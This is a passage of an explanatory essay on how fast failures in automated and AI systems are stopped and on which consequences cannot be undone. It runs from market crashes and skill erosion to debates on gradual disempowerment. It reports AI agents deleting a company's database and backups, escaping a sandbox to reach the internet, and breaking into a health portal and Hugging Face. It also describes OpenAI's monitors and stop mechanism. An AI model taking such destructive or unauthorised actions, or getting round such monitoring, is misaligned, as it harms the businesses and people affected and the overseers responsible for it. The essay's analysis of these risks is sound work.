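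Delay matters even more when an effect grows exponentially. Something that doubles every hour is 1,024 times larger after ten hours, and stopping it an hour earlier would halve its final size. If the harm accumulated at a steady rate instead, stopping it an hour earlier would prevent only a tenth of it. Exponential growth is also hard to notice in time, because after five hours the effect has reached only 3 per cent of its ten-hour size. Real effects eventually stop doubling because they run out of computers to infect or people to mislead, so the first few hours may suggest a worse outcome than the one that follows.

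People can also stop a system before they understand what is wrong with it. Suppose a pause costs $10,000, a suspected fault would do $50,000 of damage an hour, and checking takes two hours. If the fault is real, letting the system run during the check costs $100,000, so pausing first is cheaper on average when the chance of a real fault is above 10 per cent. But that chance and the damage are hard to estimate quickly during an alarm.

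### Two market accidents

Share trading was automated long before most other work, so its accidents show the effects of these delays at machine speed. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered (FOW, *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*). Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated this "flash crash" and published a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

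Investigators traced the trigger of the flash crash of 6 May 2010 to an investor who wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to an index of American shares. The contracts were worth $4.1 billion, according to *Flash Crash report released* (2010). WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* says the investor's program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The program finished selling in about 20 minutes.

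That rule could create a feedback loop. Suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 1,800 in the next. If other automated traders buy these and quickly resell them to each other, volume might rise to 40,000. The program would then sell 3,600, even though no more investors wanted to keep the contracts. *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) reprints the regulators' warning that high trading volume is not a reliable sign of how easily a market can absorb sales.

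At 2.45 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. The pause took effect without anyone needing to understand the crash, which the regulators explained in a report published on 30 September, almost five months later.

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, had no comparable safeguard on the system that failed on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

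When Knight was installing new code on eight servers, a technician missed one, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old code, so orders with that setting made the eighth server run the old code. The old code had originally stopped sending orders once it had traded enough shares. But in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted those shares without retesting the rest of the code, so the server kept sending orders after enough shares had been traded.

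In 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million, or more than $10 million a minute.

Knight's staff could have noticed the problem before the market opened. From 8.01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails that named the old code. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. When trading began at 9.30, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but could not quickly tell where it came from. The monitoring screen gave no automatic warnings, did not show the account's limit, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

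Knight's engineers looked for the cause while the system went on trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made those servers run the old code as well. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the system with those entering it. Such a control could have stopped the system before anyone found the cause, because millions of orders were coming out and only 212 had gone in.

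### Nine seconds and 54 days

In April 2026, an AI agent took nine seconds to delete the main database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental firms. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login credentials, which it tried to fix by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. The volume contained the live data, and Railway stored the backups there too, so a single command deleted both.

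The outage lasted 30 hours. PocketOS used a three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the data, which took two days. The founder, Jeremy Crane, spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

No human monitor could have noticed, understood and stopped the deletion within nine seconds. PocketOS needed safeguards in place before the command ran, such as a confirmation request or backups stored elsewhere. Crane blamed Railway more than Cursor, because Railway's interface accepted the command without confirmation. Others blamed PocketOS for giving an agent so much access. Most of the harm came after the agent had finished, while customers waited for their data. The formula leaves out this later harm because it includes only what happens until the system stops.

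In an incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026, stopping a training run took longer than detecting the problem. An agent in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that OpenAI had meant to keep off the internet. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that monitoring software detected this about 15 minutes later and that a human reviewer began investigating three minutes after that. The run continued for about two and a half hours. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the run had not stopped automatically as expected, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

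The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that OpenAI found the sandbox failure in 18 minutes but took more than eight times as long to end it. The delay probably did little damage, since the agent sent a chatbot at least 20 queries that included "What is the capital of France".

Another OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal on 18 June. Mediafax reports that OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, 54 days later, and told the Australian government on 10 September. Unless Australian officials noticed the intrusion themselves, they went 84 days without knowing about it, including 30 days when OpenAI knew. Being able to stop the agent faster would not have shortened these delays.

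### What each safeguard leaves uncovered

After the flash crash, regulators introduced more circuit breakers, which suspend trading when prices move too far. Because the limit is set in advance, trading stops without anyone first having to understand the problem or decide what to do. But circuit breakers only work when a fault pushes a measured number past its limit. Knight had a 9.5 per cent limit on how far an order's price could stray from the best price in the market, but it didn't apply to orders that Knight received before the market opened and intended for the opening auction, which included the 212. It also couldn't catch a fault that kept prices within the limit. Engineers have no measure comparable to a share price for detecting that an agent is misusing a password.

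Stopping a system can also do harm. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's driverless cars stopped and blocked fire engines. A company that wants to halt a system automatically has to know what state is safe to leave it in.

Monitoring helps developers notice problems sooner. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring system the company built after the Hugging Face break-in, which it did not trace to its own agents until 20 July. Simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system identifies concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real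 problem within another 30 minutes.

OpenAI's policy is, in effect, to stop an activity before understanding it. If the alert and the decision each take the full 30 minutes, and the stop then takes 35 seconds, the stop accounts for less than 1 per cent of the total. That total excludes any time before the detectors identify the activity as concerning. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors, so closer monitoring also costs more.

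The September incident exposed gaps in this system. Mediafax reports that agents had reached outside services in other cases, and that monitoring had not always rated these cases as severely as OpenAI expected. Some alerts had wrongly treated an agent as not having reached the outside service because it failed to get the information it was seeking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) notes that a model is easier to monitor if it includes an intention to cheat in its written reasoning.

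A monitor can be accurate and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose ten of a million agent runs involve a serious problem. A monitor that detects 99 per cent of problems and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of normal runs will produce about ten true alerts and 1,000 false ones. Staff will spend most of their time checking normal runs, so a faster monitor can make them slower to understand the real problems and decide what to do. They may also start to ignore the alerts, as Knight's staff ignored their emails.

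OpenAI addressed the last delay in November with a system called Control Room, which covers its research computers. In *Stopped in 35 secs*, Raj (2026) explains that each research job has an identification number, and the software running the model checks that the job still has permission before producing output. When a person or a monitor orders a stop, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. The delay exists because the software briefly stores recent permissions to handle the volume of requests. A job can't bypass the check because it runs outside the job's own code, and if Control Room itself fails, every job loses permission.

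OpenAI's *Control Room* makes clear that the 35 seconds start only once someone or something has decided to intervene. In September, a reliable automatic stop could have saved most of the two and a half hours if OpenAI had decided in advance which alerts should trigger it. Control Room doesn't cover OpenAI's public services, which have separate tools for taking models down. It also stops only the model's output, so a program that an agent has already started on somebody else's computer can keep running.

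Incident reporting helps people recognise a failure the next time it occurs. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) collects reports of AI incidents in an online monitor. Its entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* could alert another company to the danger of storing backups next to live data. But the entry's AI-generated summary describes "significant data loss" without mentioning that Railway recovered the data. Anyone who relied on such entries would overestimate how often agents permanently destroy data.

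Companies also have to draw the right lesson from a report. In October 2011, less than a year before its disaster, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because it had left test data in a live trading system. It fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

Some engineers want AI agents to handle the whole response, which could shorten all four delays. Boris Tane, who has started a company based on this idea, proposes that agents investigate alerts, repair what they can and call a person only for unfamiliar problems. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects this to work in many cases. But he predicts an incident in which agents try to repair something they don't understand and make it worse before a person gets involved. People would then have to work out both the original fault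 and what the agents had done to it, perhaps while the agents were still making changes. Knight's engineers made the same kind of mistake at human speed.

### How quickly knowledge of a model dates

Developers may also replace a model before people have had time to learn how it behaves. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol. By late November, it had released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. If a developer releases a version every two months and a careful study takes six months, the model studied is three versions old when the study is published.

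Some findings still hold when the model changes. Fish and colleagues first saw GPT-4 agents keep prices high, and their main result held with GPT-5.2. Judgements about what is safe may hold up less well, as the UK's AI Security Institute found after it continued to give models internet access during tests.

OpenAI had to revise its precautions within weeks. Before the Hugging Face incident, it had focused its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous. On 7 August, it concluded that Astra might have reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. A pause like this gives people more time to learn about a model before the next one replaces it.

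AI could shorten the time between new models by speeding up research, but it could also speed up the study of their risks. Whether people fall further behind depends on which speeds up more. OpenAI expects that models will soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. Automated testing can help with failures that someone has already described, but people may still need months to see how a new model changes a workplace.

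### Whether slow adoption gives people time

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that society will have much more time to detect and correct problems than the pace of new models suggests. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products and from people adopting those products. Methods can improve suddenly, but organisations have to change their habits, staff and rules to use them, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades.

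The essay's main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only when they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how people worked. The essay also points out that making software available to billions of people doesn't mean they use it, or use it for much.

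Caution slows adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of algorithms to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child abuse, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had seemed accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One reason for the difference was that its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in tests it had partly relied on a doctor's existing diagnosis.

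Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers had to improve them in small steps on real roads. The game-playing program AlphaZero needed only hours to learn chess, since it could play against itself and losing a simulated game harms nobody.

The adoption figures in the essay support this argument, though they are now old. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, which produces text or images. It had spread faster than personal computers, which 20 per cent of adults had adopted within three years of their mass-market release. But most people used generative AI only occasionally, so it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours.

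Later evidence is mixed. In a 2025 survey by S&P Global Market Intelligence, about 42 per cent of companies had abandoned most of their AI projects that year, up from 17 per cent a year earlier. SAN's *Is the AI hangover finally happening, or is something else going on?* reports these figures alongside the case of Starbucks, which withdrew an AI tool for preventing shortages nine months after its rollout began. Workers had complained that it confused oat milk with whole milk. Both look like signs of slow adoption, but the rise in abandoned projects may partly reflect more companies trying AI, since only companies that start projects can abandon them.

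AI has spread much faster in writing for the web, where Visokay and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of pages contained AI text by August 2026. A website owner can start publishing AI text without rebuilding anything or asking a regulator for permission. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger for hospitals than for jobs that people can give to a model without changing much else.

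Slow adoption would limit how much of the economy a failure can reach in a given year. It does less to slow an accident in a company that already uses AI. PocketOS, a car rental software company, lost its database to an AI agent in nine seconds, and how quickly its competitors were adopting agents made no difference. A developer can also change a product that people have already adopted, as when ChatGPT's users received the flattering version of GPT-4o without choosing it.

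The essay also argues that risks come mainly from using AI, so the speed of research matters less. The Hugging Face break-in is a counterexample, because it happened while OpenAI was testing the agents internally, and one of the models was unreleased. Models that can attack outside computers can do harm before any customer uses them.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite the flash crash as evidence that regulators can respond when automation creates a new danger, and the circuit breakers show that they can. In November 2010, the SEC also adopted a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of automated access to markets. Knight had to comply with the rule's main provisions from July 2011, more than a year before its accident. Knight's staff reviewed its controls and concluded that they met the rule, but the review did not cover what would happen if the order system malfunctioned.

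## Why some consequences cannot be undone

Stopping a system prevents further harm but does not repair the harm it has already done. When OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, it could not undo the effects of advice that users had already followed.

Some effects are easier to reverse than others. A bank can usually cancel a mistaken payment, and a company can rebuild a lost database at great expense, but nobody can make a stranger forget a medical record they have read. People treat a change as irreversible when undoing it would take too long or cost too much, even if it is physically possible.

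### Weights, data and actions that outlast a shutdown

A company that runs a model only on its own computers can switch off every copy. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can download them, and the company cannot find or erase those private copies. Weights can also leak. In 2023 Meta offered its model Llama to researchers who applied for access, and within a week anyone could download the weights online (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, 2024).

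Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model, and small teams have cheaply removed safeguards this way. A developer who discovers a dangerous ability after releasing a model can publish a safer version but can't make anyone switch to it. Bernardi and colleagues report that people have already used open-weight models to make sexual images of real people without their consent.

Publishing weights also has large benefits. Outsiders can study the model, small firms can build on it, and control over the technology is less concentrated in a few companies. Permanence can be a benefit too, because users who have the weights can keep using a version after its developer discontinues it.

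Keeping a model's weights secret may only delay the spread of its abilities. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. If costs kept falling tenfold every two years, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years, and recalling the original weights would then achieve little because others could train a similar model.

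For this reason, Bernardi and colleagues want society to prepare for AI abilities that nobody can withdraw. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write emails that trick a company's staff into revealing secrets. The company can make staff contact details harder to find, train people to recognise such emails, and keep some false documents on its servers so that a thief cannot trust what he steals. None of these measures requires control over the model. Bernardi and colleagues give them as examples and do not estimate how well they would work.

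Leaked data, like model weights, are hard to recall because copying a file leaves the original in place and nobody can count the copies. OpenAI could stop the agents that downloaded private code from Hugging Face, but stopping them did not make the code secret again. Victims can make some leaked information useless, for example by changing a password, but a patient cannot change her medical history.

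Reversing an action often depends on what somebody saved beforehand. PocketOS got its database back because Railway could still recover the data. Engineers can plan for this by having an agent move files to a folder that empties after 30 days instead of deleting them immediately. There is no similar way to take back a published lie or a completed share sale.

### Skills that people stop practising

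Withdrawing a system that does useful work also requires people who can do the work without it. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a firm whose accounting software had automated one process for years. When the firm replaced the software with a less automated system, its accountants found they could no longer perform the process, which disrupted the firm's work.

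The researchers explain the loss as a feedback loop. Because the software was reliable, the accountants paid less attention to what it was doing, practised less and checked its results less carefully. Their understanding declined, which made them rely on it more. Workers and managers may not notice such a loss while the software is running, because the work still gets done.

Losing a skill is harmless if nobody will need it again, as with changing gears by hand once all cars are automatic, but it matters when people remain responsible for work they no longer understand. An organisation can also lose a skill without anyone forgetting it. If a tenth of the staff who know a manual process leave each year and their replacements never learn it, fewer than half of those who knew it will remain after seven years.

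The best-known evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors do this partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish clinics that had introduced such a tool but used it in only some examinations. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before the tool arrived and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. At the lower rate, doctors would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000.

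The study compared two three-month periods and did not assign patients to them at random, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the periods. Tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas. Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits.

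A later trial in Norway is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. Less experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 per cent of examinations before AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent after its removal. The corresponding rates for experienced doctors were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent. Neither group did significantly worse afterwards than before.

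The two results may be compatible, because Budzyń's team tested doctors who were still using AI in other examinations, while Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors who no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. However, some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase of their trial, so it could have missed a modest loss.

Even if the loss of skill is real, it has to be weighed against the gains from using AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites two randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by roughly 9 and 14 percentage points. Suppose a hospital gains nine points in examinations with AI and loses six in those without. It finds more adenomas overall if it uses AI in more than 40 per cent of examinations. This threshold is only illustrative, because the figures come from different hospitals. But a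 hospital that has lost some skill may still have good reason to keep the tool, and may then grow more dependent on it.

Experiments in other fields also find that people perform worse when AI is taken away. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment with 585 people in which those who had used AI for fraction problems solved fewer than the others once they had to work alone. Riva, La Rocca and colleagues caution in *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) that a drop straight after losing help may reflect lower motivation rather than lost ability.

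Their review also shows that the tool's design matters. In a trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students, unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor raised marks by 48 per cent in practice sessions but lowered them by 17 per cent in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions largely avoided the loss. Customer-support workers at one company kept part of their improvement when their AI assistant was out of service. Most of the studies lasted minutes to weeks, so it is still unknown how long the losses or gains last.

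### Users and rivals who resist a withdrawal

People can also come to want a system they could manage without. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they preferred GPT-4o's writing and others because they felt they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that share still amounted to hundreds of thousands of people.

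GPT-4o's flattery had forced a rollback four months before the protests. Some users may have become attached to the trait that OpenAI considered harmful. In research that Riva and colleagues review, models approved of users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, and participants preferred the more flattering models. But the protesters were self-selected, so their complaints don't show how common this attachment was. Losing the model also harmed people who relied on it.

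A company that withdraws a product may lose customers to a rival that keeps selling a similar one. Suppose two companies each earn 50 from a product with a harmful feature, and each product with the feature costs each company 15 through lost public trust. If both keep the feature, each is left with 20. If only one removes it, 20 in sales moves to its rival, leaving it with 15 and the rival with 55. If both remove it, each has 50. Each company earns more by keeping the feature whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both removed it than if both kept it.

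A rule that binds both companies would solve this problem, but a promise by only one of them might not last. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. However, competition doesn't always stop a company from reversing a release. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update even though users in its trial had seemed to like it.

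### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem these obstacles create for anyone trying to govern a technology. Early on, people can change it easily but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, changing it has become expensive, difficult and slow. In 1908, for example, engineers and governments could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could predict the air pollution that millions of cars would cause.

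A technology becomes hard to change partly because people reorganise their lives around it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that groups with an interest in keeping it also form, and they obstruct efforts to control it. Once cities had suburbs that people could reach only by car, drivers, builders and oil companies all had reasons to oppose restrictions on cars. ChatGPT had been available for less than three years when its users successfully fought the removal of GPT-4o.

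The dilemma describes a tendency, and both parts of it have exceptions. Wiener foresaw some dangers of learning machines decades before today's models. Governments have phased out substances that industries depended on, such as lead in petrol and the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, but those efforts took many years, and manufacturers needed substitutes.

Collingridge advised choosing technologies and policies that people can correct cheaply once they discover a mistake, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. A hospital could follow this advice by having doctors perform some colonoscopies without AI, and a company could follow it by keeping a second supplier and rehearsing a manual process every few months. This flexibility costs money every year and looks wasteful as long as nothing goes wrong.

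### The gradual disempowerment argument

Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended this concern from single technologies to society as a whole in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power and without any sudden jump in ability. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
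2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people's work and thought.
3. If AI takes over that work and thought, institutions will need people less, and people will have less influence over them.
4. Institutions already reward some behaviour that harms people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Losing influence in one area weakens it in others, as when a company uses its wealth to obtain laws that make it wealthier.
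6. Together, these changes could leave people unable to command resources or affect important decisions, and perhaps unable to secure their own survival.

A government that depends on taxes from wages has a selfish reason to keep its people healthy, educated and employed. If it collected most of its revenue from data centres instead, it would lose that reason, though voters could still demand schools and hospitals. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate how much influence their work gives them over governments, because no society has ever done without human labour.

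Critics reply that people can keep their power even if they lose their jobs. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, points out that if AI systems earn no wages, the income they produce goes to their owners, and that if they do earn wages, governments could tax those wages heavily and give the money to people. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people would still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

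These replies work better against the claim that everyone will lose power than against the claim that most people will. The notes' author accepts that ownership could become very concentrated and that states might neglect citizens whose labour they no longer need. He or she guesses that all humans losing power while AI does what people want is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Laws about voting and taxes protect people only while officials and the systems they use obey those laws, and Kulveit argues that the pressure to obey would weaken.

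Another proposal is to give everyone an AI representative that negotiates and argues for them. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that companies and governments would have representatives too, and could pay for much more capable ones. At present, a person in a dispute with a large company may outwit its lawyers, because both sides depend on human minds. A cheap model would have less chance against an expensive one. A company's agents would also share an aim, so they could coordinate more easily than the representatives of millions of people with different aims. The essay still favours personal representatives, but says people would also need a state committed to preserving their influence.

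The slow pace of the process might give people time to resist it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit's scenario and a similar one for including feedback that makes matters worse but not feedback that slows them down. People who lose jobs or influence may organise, strike, sue or vote for restrictions. Jedlička adds that this resistance could cause serious conflict, perhaps before the technology that people fear has arrived.

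Kulveit's conclusion also requires the loss of influence to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that dependence and temporary delegation are not enough, because people must also have lost every realistic way to regain influence. Modern societies, for example, depend completely on electricity but still regulate the companies that supply it. The first five steps could therefore all be true while people kept enough power to reverse the process. Kulveit and colleagues can point to known incentives for the early steps, but they have no precedent for a whole society permanently losing its influence.

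*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes another route to a lasting loss of control, in which separate harms worsen one another. For instance, cheap disinformation might weaken a government just as it has to deal with mass unemployment. Bales argues only that this route is plausible enough to investigate, and sets aside ways AI might help people cope with the same harms.

### The value of keeping options open

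If people might later regret a decision and be unable to reverse it, they have a reason to wait even if the decision looks good on average. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument about environmental decisions in 1974. A government that preserves an ancient forest can still allow logging later, but once loggers cut it down, nobody can restore it within a human lifetime. If the government expects to learn more about the forest's value, being able to decide later is valuable in itself, even if the government cares only about average outcomes.

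The same reasoning applies to an imaginary AI system that has an 80 per cent chance of being good. If it is good, a full release produces a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. If it is not, any full release causes a permanent loss of 60. A release to a tenth of users does a tenth as much good or harm.

| Choice | If the system is good | If it is bad | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release fully now | 20 | −60 | 4 |
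| Wait one period and find out which it is | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Wait one period and learn nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release to a tenth of users and find out | 11 | −6 | 7.6 |

Releasing now has a positive average value, so a developer who compared it only with never releasing would go ahead. Waiting is worth twice as much if it reveals whether the system is good or bad, because the developer can then release a good system and abandon a bad one. If the developer learns nothing, a full release in the second period would be worth 8 − 12, or −4, so the best choice is never to release, and waiting has achieved nothing.

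Changing the assumptions can change the best choice:

- **What waiting reveals.** If waiting has only some chance of revealing the answer, it beats an immediate release when that chance is above 50 per cent.
- **How much of the loss is permanent.** If withdrawing a bad system after one period would limit the loss to 30, releasing now would be worth 10, which is better than waiting. The two choices are equal at a loss of 40.
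- **How likely the system is to be good.** Above about 86 per cent, an immediate release is better even if waiting would reveal the answer.
- **Whether a small release stays small.** If one early user leaks the weights and a bad system then does the full damage of 60, the value of the small release falls from 7.6 to −3.2.

The value of a small release also depends on the harm showing up in time. If a trial exposes a bad system only half the time, and the developer fully releases the system when the trial exposes no problem, the trial is worth about 2, less than an immediate release. A small release is attractive for a product that runs on the developer's own computers and whose failures appear quickly, because the release provides information that waiting often cannot.

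### Precaution, trial and error, and the costs of delay

Supporters of precaution give the most weight to the possibility of permanent loss. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Some versions of the precautionary principle go further and require the developer to show that a technology is safe before anyone may use it.

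The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky opposed that stricter demand in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that people discover what is safe largely by trying things, noticing mistakes and correcting them. A society that forbids every trial with an uncertain result also gives up the safety improvements it would have discovered. Wildavsky preferred to build resilience, the general ability to recover from unexpected harm, though he accepted that preventing a danger makes sense when people understand it well.

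In the example, Wildavsky's approach is better when people learn more from using a system than from waiting, and can repair most of the damage. Precaution is better when the loss is large and permanent and people can learn something useful by waiting. The same company could therefore reasonably experiment with a customer-service agent, whose mistakes it can correct with refunds, but be much more cautious about publishing the weights of a model that can attack computers, even though both count as "releasing AI".

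Delay also harms people, although they are harder to identify. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial in which 105,934 women had their breast screening read either by staff using AI or in the standard way. Doctors found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and staff had 44 per cent less reading to do. At those rates, a programme screening a million women would find about 1,400 more cancers with AI. If the programme put off adopting the tool for another round of screening, no woman could know whether hers was one of the cancers missed because of the delay.

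The effect of delay on deaths is less certain, because the trial did not measure them and some of the extra cancers might never have caused illness. Some delays also do less harm. In a trial of open-ended diagnosis, also described by Sánchez, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and doctors without it scored 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Delaying the tool in that form would have done patients little harm. The model alone scored 92 per cent, so the larger benefit may have depended on finding a better way to use it.

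Warnings about unintended harm need the same scrutiny as promises of benefit. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman showed that opponents of reform had used the same few arguments for two centuries, against the French Revolution, the extension of the vote and the welfare state. One was that a reform would produce the opposite of what its supporters wanted. Hirschman accepted that this sometimes happens, but thought people made the claim far more often than the facts justified. He also criticised reformers for their habit of insisting that disaster would follow without immediate action.

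Both habits are common in arguments about AI. Opponents of a new safety law may say that it will drive research to less careful countries, and opponents of a new model may say that it will make its users less capable. Either could be right, but such arguments are so easy to make that they are weak evidence until somebody measures the effect. One example is the warning that AI would make doctors worse at their jobs. The Polish study gave it some support, but the Norwegian trial then found no lasting loss of skill.
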